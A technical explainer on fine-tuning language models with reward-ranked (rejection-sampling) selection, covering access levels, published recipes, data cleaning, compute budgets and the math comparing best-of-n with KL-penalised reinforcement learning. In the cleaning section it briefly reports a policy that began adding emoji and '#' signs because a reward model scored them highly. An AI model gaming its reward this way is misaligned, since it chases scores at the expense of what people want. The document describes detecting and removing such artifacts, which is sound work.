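# Fine-tuning on reward-selected samples without access to a model's gradients

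## What is reward-ranked selection, and what access does it need?

Reward-ranked selection improves a language model by training it on its own best output. A developer samples several answers to each of many prompts, scores every answer, and trains the model further on the best ones. The developer needs only the samples, the scores, and someone to run ordinary training on a file of examples. The method is therefore the natural substitute for developers who cannot run reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a model directly on scores.

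### One prompt, four answers

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who train the company's models, has a model answer questions about the security policy of Copernicus, an invented firm. One question concerns the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The guide lists four possible answers with a score for each:

| Answer, shortened | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the security portal has the compliance documents | 1.0 | Fully correct |
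| Yes, it follows GDPR standards | 0.75 | Leaves out the documents |
| It may comply, but it provides no documentation | 0.5 | Speculative |
| No, it does not follow GDPR standards | 0.0 | False |

Suppose a model writes four answers to the same question. The developer keeps the highest-scoring answer and deletes the other three. The question and the kept answer go into a training file as one example of what the model should learn to give. The file includes neither the score nor the rejected answers, so a reader could not tell it from one written by a human expert.

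### The basic terms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and each sample is a draw from that distribution. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The base model is the policy before the training under discussion.

The reward is the number assigned to an answer, whatever produces that number. Sometimes it can come from a verifier, a program that checks an answer and returns right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used verifiers for instructions like "Answer without the letter u", which a few lines of code can check.

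Tact and clarity have no such test, so developers train a reward model to predict how good people would judge an answer to be. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on post-training, gives the usual formula. If the two answers have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

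1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding ten to every score would not change this, because only the difference between scores matters. A score of 3 on one prompt is therefore hard to compare with a score of 3 on another, and this kind of training best supports ranking answers to the same prompt. Even at this, reward models make many mistakes. In the benchmark that Malik and colleagues built, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. The top-ranked model on their list did so for 77.6% of maths prompts and 66.3% of prompts with precise instructions, compared with 25% for guessing.

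Commercial training services call the scoring component a grader, which can be a program, a model or a combination of the two. In OpenAI's guide, the grader for Copernicus gives half the weight to an exact match on a short verdict and half to another model's score for the explanation.

Supervised fine-tuning makes example answers more probable. The training program computes the loss by adding up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answer. The program then adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to reduce the loss. As Lambert explains, the loss usually excludes the question's tokens, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

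KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy from the base model. For a prompt x, with π for the policy after training and π₀ for the base model, it is

KL = Σ π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. A policy that always gives an answer which the base model gave a quarter of the time has moved ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. The figure grows without limit as the policy shifts its weight to answers that the base model almost never gave. Developers who worry about such drift subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward.

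### What reinforcement learning does with the same scores

Reinforcement learning uses all four Copernicus scores. OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to train its instruction-following models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), with a reward model's output as the reward. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from an additional network, the critic. It makes answers that beat the prediction more probable and answers that fall short less probable, and it limits how far a single update can go. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the critic and compares each answer with the others in its group. The Copernicus scores average 0.56. Subtracting that average and dividing by the standard deviation gives weights of about +1.2, +0.5, −0.2 and −1.5, and GRPO raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its weight.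 Keeping only the best answer is equivalent to using weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the nearly complete answer contributes nothing to training, and the false answer becomes less probable only to the extent that the best answer takes up more of the total probability.

### Choosing at answering time, or training on the choice

Reward-ranked selection can be used without any training. In best-of-n, a developer draws n answers to a user's question and returns the one with the highest reward. If a model solves a problem one time in five and a verifier recognises correct solutions, best-of-4 succeeds 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. But the system has to generate and check four answers for every question. The reward must also work at the moment of answering, so a verifier that compares answers with a key can't help with a question whose answer isn't yet known.

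Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the common name for supervised fine-tuning on answers that a reward or verifier has kept. It moves the sampling and scoring of multiple answers from inference to training. The trained model then answers once, without the reward, and what it learned may carry over to prompts outside the training set. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the training as learning from the best-of-n policy. One draw from the new model may still be worse than the best of n draws from the old one.

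In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The network learned by imitating a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations before each move. Without doing any search itself, the trained network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. The researchers then used the network to guide the search, and the guided version beat the plain one in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

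Anthony and colleagues say that how fast such a loop can learn is limited by how much better the search is than the network, and by how closely the newly trained network approaches the search. Similar limits apply to language models. If all n answers are equally good, selecting among them gains nothing, and if training reproduces the selected answers poorly, much of the gain from selection is lost.

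Anthony and colleagues called their loop expert iteration, and *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, in the same terms. For language models, sampling many answers and scoring them replaces the tree search. OpenAI sold early models trained in roughly this way under the name FeedME, which *SuperHF* (2023) expands as "feedback made easy". *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's own index of its models, which lists text-davinci-002 as trained on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers rated 7 out of 7, and text-davinci-003 as trained with PPO. Many outsiders had assumed that text-davinci-002 was also trained with reinforcement learning, until *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected this. According to a comment on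 the post, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, so FeedME was not simply a model learning from its own current output. Dong and colleagues named reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) in 2023. They replaced the labellers with a reward model and drew each round's samples from the latest version of the model.

### Who computes the gradients

The phrase "without gradient access" can mislead, because fine-tuning always uses gradients. A gradient records, for every weight in the model, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and training follows it downhill. When a developer lacks access, somebody else computes the gradients, on hardware and with weights that the developer may never see. How much the developer can still do depends on what the model's owner exposes. Five levels cover the usual arrangements:

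| Access | What the developer can do | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | Send prompts and receive answers | Best-of-n; training some other model on the selected answers |
| Sampling and uploads | Also submit example answers for supervised training | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning; expert iteration, if the service will train a tuned model again |
| Hosted reinforcement learning | Submit prompts and a grader of a supported type | The provider's own reinforcement learning algorithm |
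| Gradient steps | Choose the data and the loss for every update | PPO, GRPO, KL penalties, custom losses |
| The weights | Run, inspect and change the model on any suitable hardware | All of these, and methods that read or edit the model's internals |

Uploading only good answers gives the model no bad ones to learn from. Some providers partly address this by offering DPO (direct preference optimisation), which takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists DPO beside supervised training. A KL penalty is harder to arrange through uploads. Dong and colleagues include it in the ranking by subtracting from each answer's reward a multiple of the log ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the original. A developer can do this only if the service reveals those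 probabilities.

Hosted reinforcement learning lets the developer influence the reward but gives them almost no control over the algorithm. On OpenAI's service, the customer writes a grader from the supported types, and the platform samples answers, scores them and applies policy-gradient updates, which change the weights to raise the expected reward. OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve this way. Selection has the same limit, since a verifier that rejects every answer leaves an empty training file. OpenAI is also phasing out the service. Its *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model the service supported, and January 6, 2027 as the date when OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs of any kind.

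"RFT" can refer to two different procedures. OpenAI uses it for reinforcement fine-tuning, which learns from low-scoring answers as well as high-scoring ones. Researchers also use it for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the selected answers. OpenAI's guide adds to the confusion by describing reinforcement fine-tuning at one point as "sampling many answers and choosing the best ones".

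Thinking Machines' *Tinker* is a service that lets developers control individual gradient steps. The developer writes a training loop on an ordinary computer, calling one function to compute gradients for a batch of data and another to apply them. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* describes built-in losses for supervised and policy-gradient training, and a way to use any other differentiable loss that requires an extra pass through the model. Tinker works with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and customers can download the weights they train. They pay mainly for the hardware and engineering, so a developer may need a service like this to get gradients even when the weights are public.

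Selection can also be useful to people who have the model's weights, because it needs less memory than PPO. PPO typically keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, a reference copy of the original for the KL penalty, the critic and the reward model. Dong and colleagues point out that in selection, sampling, scoring and training can run as separate jobs with one model loaded at a time. Anyone who has the hardware for supervised fine-tuning of a given model can therefore use their method.

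### Gradients, data and control of the reward

A developer may also lack training data or control of the reward, whether or not it has access to gradients. For example, a law firm with ten thousand questions, a reliable answer key and a contract that allows only uploads lacks only gradient access, so selection suits it well.

A university group with an open-weight model is in nearly the opposite position. It can compute any gradient but may have no reference answers. It can sample answers from the model to train on, but it still needs prompts and a way to tell which answers are good. For FeedME, OpenAI's labellers judged the answers by hand. On a commercial service, having plenty of data does not guarantee being able to train on it. OpenAI automatically screens every training file before a job can use it.

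Whoever controls the reward decides what counts as a good answer. The customer of a hosted service can write a grader, but only from the options the provider offers. Someone who ranks answers with a public reward model adopts the preferences of the people who labelled its training pairs. A contractor whose client scores the answers with a hidden test can neither choose nor see the scoring rule. Access to the model's weights would not change that. It would let the contractor optimise the client's score more thoroughly, which is desirable only if the hidden test rewards the right things.

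## How is a round of selection and fine-tuning carried out?

A round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning turns a list of prompts into a training file, and the file into a new model. It has eight steps:

1. Choose the prompts.
2. Sample n answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every answer.
4. Select the answers to keep.
5. Clean the selection by removing duplicates, truncated answers and anything that scored well for a bad reason.
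6. Fine-tune a model on what remains.
7. Evaluate the new model on prompts outside the training file.
8. Repeat with the new model, or stop.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method as widely used but poorly documented, with no standard implementation. Much of the public evidence about the individual steps comes from six recipes published in 2022 and 2023.

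### The early recipes

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before answering. The model wrote one solution per question, and the researchers kept it if the final answer matched the key. When the answer was wrong, they showed the model the correct one, asked for reasoning that led to it, and deleted this hint before training. They tested the method on CommonsenseQA, which consists of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 36.6% with a few worked examples in the prompt, 68.8% after training on its own correct solutions, and 72.5% when the researchers added the hinted solutions. A version of GPT-3 thirty times larger than GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, scored 73.0%.

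RAFT, from Dong and colleagues, uses a reward model instead of an answer key and keeps the best answer to each prompt. ReST (reinforced self-training) samples a large batch once and trains on it several times, raising the minimum score each time. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified ReST into ReST-EM for tasks with right and wrong answers. *SuperHF* shortens the round to one training step, after which the updated model writes the next answers. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta relied on rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone for its chat models until the fourth of five versions, and then added PPO on top.

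| Recipe | Answers per prompt | Answers kept | Model that each round trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1 | Correct ones, plus hinted solutions to failed problems | Original |
| RAFT | 8, 16 or 32 | The best one per prompt | Latest |
| ReST | Many | All above a threshold that rises during the round | Latest |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Correct ones, up to 10 per problem | Original |
| SuperHF | 16 | The best one | Latest |
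| Llama 2 | Unpublished | The best one per prompt, later joined by the best from earlier rounds | Original |

### Choosing prompts

Selection works best on prompts where the model succeeds only some of the time. Singh and colleagues sorted the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, by how often the base model solved them. Every group improved after training, but the largest gains came on questions that the base model got right between 25% and 75% of the time.

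A modest number of prompts can be enough. In the same experiments, training on 1,000 MATH questions produced a large gain. Training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000. The researchers attributed this to chance variation between runs, which they lacked the resources to repeat. Lambert notes that developers often reuse the prompts from an earlier stage of supervised training, and that this can cause some overfitting.

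Prompts that the model rarely solves need many samples. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 samples contain a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%, and 64 samples with probability 96%. STaR's hints can produce a solution with fewer samples, but a model that already knows the answer can reach it through faulty reasoning. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that hints produced many more solutions with correct answers and faulty reasoning, so they drew more samples instead. Zelikman and colleagues had reported the opposite. When they replaced hints with sampling at higher temperatures, the samples reached correct answers by bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The disagreement may be because their model, GPT-J, was far weaker than the PaLM 2 models in the later work, and because a guess is right a fifth of the time on a five-option question.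 In either case, it makes sense to read some of the kept solutions as well as check their answers.

Some developers now repair failed answers. *Iterative SFT (iSFT)* (2025), a post by Baseten, a company that hosts and trains models, describes how a strong model explains what is wrong with an answer and rewrites it until it passes, usually within two attempts. This can save a lot of sampling, since plain selection at a 5% success rate needs about 20 samples for every example it keeps. On two medical note-writing tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 66–78% after training on repaired answers, compared with 52–56% after training on Gemini 2.5 Pro's unrepaired answers. Baseten didn't compare repair with ordinary selection, and part of the gain comes from a stronger model's help, because Gemini did both the grading and the rewriting.

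### How many answers, and how varied

Touvron and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per prompt and plotted the maximum and median reward, averaged over their training prompts. As the number of answers grew, the maximum kept rising while the median stayed flat. The gap between the two curves is roughly what a developer could gain by training on the best answer instead of a typical one.

The gap between the best answer and the average grows more and more slowly as n increases. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 4 answers scores on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.8 and the best of 64 scores 2.3. Dong and colleagues prove a bound of the same shape for rewards of limited size: the best answer's advantage grows at most with the square root of ln n. In their experiments, training raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.18 with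 n = 8, to 2.25 with n = 16 and to 2.33 with n = 32. Quadrupling the samples thus increased the improvement by about a tenth. Training time rose only from 5 hours to 7, because the runs with larger n settled after 10–12 rounds, while the run with n = 8 needed 15–18. A larger n also moves the policy further from the base model.

More samples help only if they differ. Developers control this mainly through temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores for the next token before they are converted into probabilities. If one token is twice as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 2.7 times as likely at 0.7 and 1.7 times as likely at 1.3. STaR used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so a second sample would have been identical to the first. ReST-EM sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

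Dong and colleagues tried three temperatures with n = 8. Before any training, the best of eight answers had an average reward of 3.41 at temperature 0.7 and 2.48 at temperature 1.0. After training, the two models' rewards were much closer, at 2.20 and 2.14, and the model trained on the temperature 1.0 samples wrote more varied text. Raising n to 32 at temperature 1.0 increased the final reward to 2.29. They therefore recommend the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger n to make up for the weaker answers.

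The best temperature can change between rounds. For a Llama 2 model that had already been through this training, Touvron and colleagues found that the best of 10 to 100 sampled answers had the highest reward at a temperature of 1.2–1.3. Training had made the model's answers more alike, so a higher temperature was needed to vary them. A developer who keeps the first round's temperature may end up comparing nearly identical answers.

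How high the temperature can be set depends on which tokens the sampler allows. Top-k sampling chooses from the k most likely tokens at each step, while top-p sampling chooses from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, which grows quickly as the temperature rises. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested 22 sampler settings on eight models with texts of about 8,000 tokens. The more tokens a setting typically allowed, the worse the text was, whichever rule the sampler used, and no setting remained usable above roughly 100 tokens per step. ReST-EM's limit of 40 is below that level, which makes it a sensible precaution.

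One model can generate the answers and another can be fine-tuned on them. Meta sampled only from its largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the selected answers. Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S improved more when fine-tuned on solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. Dong and colleagues raised GPT-Neo-2.7B's average reward from −1.23 to 0.21 by training it on its own best answers, and to 0.74 by training it on LLaMA-7B's best answers.

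### Scoring and selecting

With a reward model, the developer has to decide whether answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt or with all answers in the batch. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four answers to each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Kept as best for the prompt | Kept among the top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
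| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

Both rules keep five answers, but the overall ranking keeps two from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5. This is an improvement if a score of 0.6 indicates a poor answer, but the reward model may just give low scores to everything on that subject. For this reason, Dong and colleagues chose the best answer per prompt. They note that an overall ranking works where scores on different prompts are comparable, and that it uses samples more efficiently because it needs only one answer per prompt.

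A threshold of 0.65 would keep the same five answers as the overall ranking here, but on another batch it might keep fifty, or none. ReST raises the threshold in steps, so a developer can use one expensive set of samples for several training passes, starting with many answers and then training on fewer, higher-scoring ones. This has no use when the reward is only right or wrong, because any threshold between 0 and 1 keeps exactly the correct answers, and ReST-EM drops it. Per-prompt ranking, by contrast, keeps an example from every prompt even if all its answers are bad. Adding a minimum score easily fixes this.

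With a verifier, the usual difficulty is that easy problems produce too many correct answers. Without a cap, a problem the model solves 30 times out of 32 would have 30 times the weight of one it solves once. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per problem for both MATH and APPS, a set of programming tasks.

They also tested whether it is worth keeping more than one solution to the same question, using about 5,000 MATH questions that PaLM 2-L had solved correctly at least once. Training on one of the model's own solutions per question worked better than training on one human-written solution per question, and several rounds with many solutions per question worked better still. That last comparison changes both the number of solutions and the number of rounds, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

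Lambert suggests training a second model on answers picked at random from the same samples, a check that few of the recipes included. If the model trained on the selected answers does no better than the second model, the reward model isn't providing useful information on those prompts, and any improvement came from the extra training.

### Cleaning the file

Duplicates matter because five copies of an answer count five times in the loss. Duplicates are common at low temperatures and when answers are short. Exact copies are easy to remove, but removing near-copies requires a rule for when two answers count as different, such as when they use different sequences of calculations.

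Answers that hit the length limit should usually be removed too. They break off before the special token that marks the end of an answer, so training on many of them doesn't teach the model to stop.

The remaining task is to find features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. In an early version of RAFT, the reward model gave higher scores to answers containing emoji or the # sign, and the policy soon began adding both to its answers at random. Dong and colleagues noticed because measures of variety in the selected data fell quickly, and they solved the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected answers before training. Selection makes this kind of repair easy because the complete training set exists as a file before anyone updates the model. But someone has to inspect that file, and they could miss a flaw subtler than emoji even after checking the statistics and reading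 quickly through the answers.

### Fine-tuning

The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the answer's tokens, including the one that ends it. Dong and colleagues trained on each selected batch twice, at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used RAFT's recipe with 2,048 prompts per round and 32 answers to each prompt. It tried three learning rates and chose 1 × 10⁻⁵. STaR began with 40 training steps and used 20% more in each round, because training slowly at first gave better final models.

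The prompt in the training file can differ from the one that produced the answer. A developer can sample with detailed instructions or worked examples and then leave them out of the file, so that the model learns to answer as if it had seen them. STaR removes its hints this way, but keeping its worked examples in front of the question during training raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 60.9% to 68.8% in the version without hints. Singh and colleagues also kept their worked examples during training.

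SuperHF adds a penalty to the loss to keep the policy near the original model π₀. The penalty is a multiple of

Σ π₀(y|x) · ln( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ),

which is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. It becomes large when the new policy stops giving answers that the original gave often. The usual form instead penalises answers that the original almost never gave. In a sweep of training settings, 85.4% of SuperHF runs increased the reward, and none of them diverged. Developers who can only upload examples have to limit drift by other means, such as fewer training steps.

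### Evaluating and repeating

A second round requires choosing separately which model writes the new answers and which model trains on them. The recipes use the latest model to write the answers. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found this far more sample-efficient than going back to the starting model each time. Singh and colleagues tested it on MATH by giving PaLM 2-L a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. Accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three.

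The methods also differ in which model they train each round. STaR and ReST-EM train the original model again on the latest samples, while RAFT and ReST continue from the latest model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming with PaLM 2-S*, a model specialised for code. Results on APPS were similar, but models retrained from the original did much better on HumanEval, a programming test whose problems were not in the training data. Restarting discards any side effects of earlier rounds. It also suits developers who work through a commercial service, because the service only has to fine-tune its original model and let them sample from the result, not fine-tune that result again.

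Singh and colleagues justify the loop with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique. Let s be the probability that policy π answers prompt x correctly. For any distribution q that covers only correct answers,

ln s ≥ −KL(q‖π), where KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y|x) · ln( q(y|x) / π(y|x) ).

The two sides are equal when q consists of π's own correct answers, each with its probability divided by s. Sampling from π and discarding the wrong answers draws from this q. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the policy to reduce KL(q‖π), which raises the right-hand side, a lower bound on the new policy's ln s. So a round cannot lower ln s on a training prompt if the new policy fits that prompt's correct answers at least as well as the old one did.

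The argument applies only to prompts in the training set. In ReST-EM, accuracy rose steadily with every round on the training problems but not on the test problems. PaLM 2-L gained 6.3 points on MATH over all rounds, most of them in the first. On APPS, nearly all of the gain came in the first round, and the second made results worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH. These results are a good reason to hold out some prompts from training and to stop when the score on them stops rising, which may be after a single round.

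Later rounds can also weaken skills the model learned in earlier ones. Meta trained each version of Llama 2's chat model, up to the third, only on answers from the version before it. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training set. Touvron and colleagues say that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, though they give no figures. Even without figures, keeping old samples seems worthwhile because they take little storage.

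A single accuracy figure would not have revealed the rhymes. Singh and colleagues also tested their models on 23 difficult tasks outside mathematics and programming and found no major losses. They also measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the base model at every k they tried, usually by the largest margin at k = 1. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR-style training often damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A developer whose users rely on the model to signal doubt should measure calibration after each round.

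### Selecting steps instead of whole runs

A language model working as an agent may take dozens of steps, such as opening files, editing code and running commands, before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Selecting whole runs discards the good steps in failed runs and keeps the mistakes in successful ones. In one public collection of about 25,000 runs on software problems, 61% failed.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from this collection. They had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, label each step of the failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful. They then masked the harmful steps, which means that the steps stayed in the file as context but did not count in the loss. The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, could thus learn how the agent recovered from a mistake without learning to make it. The test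 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which automatic tests check the repair:

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| All 10,000 runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| All 10,000 runs, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| All 10,000 runs, harmful steps masked everywhere | 29.4% |

Compared with training on all the runs, discarding the failed ones added 2.4 points, and masking only the harmful steps in them added 3.7. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3 points). Most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger teacher model that wrote the runs, not from selection. Training on all the runs, including the failures, took the student from 7.0% to 28.5%. An agent that trains on its own runs would have no stronger teacher to imitate,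 and the experiment doesn't show how much masking would help it.

Masking also did not extend the range of problems the student could solve. With seven attempts per problem, it solved 45.8% after either kind of training. Masking did improve how reliably the student solved them on a single attempt.

The labels were often wrong. On 444 hand-labelled steps, the second model found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors may be why masking steps in successful runs as well as failed ones made the result worse, although Slinko and colleagues also found that models trained on the same data can differ by about a point. A more accurate labeller might produce a larger gain. For now the cautious choice is to mask steps only in failed runs, provided that the training service can exclude individual steps from the loss.

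### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has 1,000 math problems of 100 tokens each, an answer key and a model with 8 billion parameters. If the model writes n = 16 answers to each problem, averaging 500 tokens per answer, it produces 16,000 answers, or 8 million tokens.

How many of these end up in the training file depends on the difficulty of the problems and on the cap. If the problems fall into three groups, the expected numbers are:

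| Problems | Success rate | Correct answers | Kept, at most 4 per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy | 90% | 5,760 | 1,600 |
| 300 medium | 40% | 1,920 | 1,174 |
| 300 hard | 5% | 240 | 240 |
| Total | | 7,920 | 3,014 |

The cap reduces the easy problems' share of the file from 73% to 53% and raises the hard problems' share from 3% to 8%. About 130 of the hard problems got no correct answer, so they are missing from the file.

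By a common approximation, generating or reading one token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one token takes six. Sampling then takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training twice on the file's 1.8 million tokens, including the prompts, takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. Keeping one answer for each of the 1,000 prompts would reduce training to about 0.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than half as many as sampling.

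Sampling generally takes longer than you would estimate from these figures, because a model generates an answer one token at a time but can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once during training. Checking answers against a key takes very little computation. A reward model as large as the policy would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations to process all 16,000 answers with their prompts, which is more than it took to generate the answers.

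Paying a strong commercial model to judge long agent runs can cost more than everything else in a round. Slinko and colleagues spent $660 labelling 5,000 runs, or about 13 cents each. At that rate, labelling 16 runs for each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $2,100.

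## How close is best-of-n selection to what reinforcement learning aims for?

Exact formulas exist for both the optimal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and the output distribution of best-of-n sampling, so the two can be compared without training a model. They are usually close. It is harder to be sure that rejection-sampling fine-tuning comes as close, because the fine-tuned model often reproduces the selected answers only partly.

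### What best-of-n does to the base model

Take a single prompt and suppose that no two answers to it have the same reward. For an answer y, let F(y) be the share of the base model's samples that score lower. Best-of-n returns y when one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so the policy that best-of-n produces is

π_n(y) = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π₀(y).

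With n = 4, an answer that beats 90% of samples becomes 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely as under the base model. A median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer that beats only 10% of samples becomes 250 times less likely. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so it rarely returns one that the base model almost never writes.

Best-of-n selection beats a single base sample with probability n/(n + 1). If we draw n + 1 answers and set one aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best, and the selected answer loses only when the opponent is the best, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

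The KL divergence from the base model is the average of ln(n · F^(n−1)) over the selected answers. The F of a selected answer is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/n. This gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4, 16 and 64, the win rates are 80%, 94% and 98.5%, and the KL divergences are 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that one draw always beats the rest, but a model can give the same answer twice, and a verifier can mark many different answers correct. Once one draw has the top score, further draws with that score don't change the policy, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

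Their simplest example is a model with two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n gives the bad answer with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its KL divergence from the model cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the value for a policy that always gives the good answer. The formula, however, gives 3.17 for n = 64. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half the comparisons end in ties and each tie counts as half a win. By the same reasoning, selection with a verifier that passes 5% of samples cannot move the policy more than ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

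For long answers the error is usually negligible. If no answer has a probability above δ and no two different answers tie, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The error matters more for short factual answers. On prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose for Gemma 9B at about n = 20. Published graphs that rely on the formula overstate how far best-of-n moves from the base model, which makes it look slightly worse than it is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to cases where different answers can have the same reward.

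### The policy that reinforcement learning aims for

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over answers drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the exponentially tilted distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the second formula for r and substitute the result into the first. The objective becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

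Both policies multiply the base probabilities by a factor that rises with the reward. In the tilted distribution, this factor depends on the size of the reward, while in best-of-n it depends only on the reward's rank. But best-of-n is also a tilted distribution, because F^(n−1) equals e^((n−1) ln F). As Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BOND*, it exactly solves the reinforcement learning problem for the reward ln F with β = 1/(n − 1), so β = 1/3 when n = 4. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024) reached essentially the same conclusion in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

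The reward ln F mainly penalizes bad answers. An answer gains 3.9 by moving from the 1st percentile to the median, but only 0.7 by moving from the median to the top. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves ln F unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning would need a β ten times larger to keep the same policy. This invariance is useful with reward models, because their scores are hard to compare across prompts.

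The price of using ranks depends on how the rewards are distributed. Suppose they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Tilting then shifts the whole curve upwards without changing its width, and the largest possible gain at a given KL divergence is σ√(2 · KL). Mroueh proves that no policy can gain more than this as long as extreme rewards are no more common than in a bell curve. The table compares best-of-n with the best that any policy could do at the same KL divergence:

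| n | KL (nats) | Win rate | Highest possible win rate | Gain in average reward | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 2.34σ | 2.52σ |

On win rate there is almost nothing left to gain. On average reward, best-of-n achieves 91–93% of what is possible.

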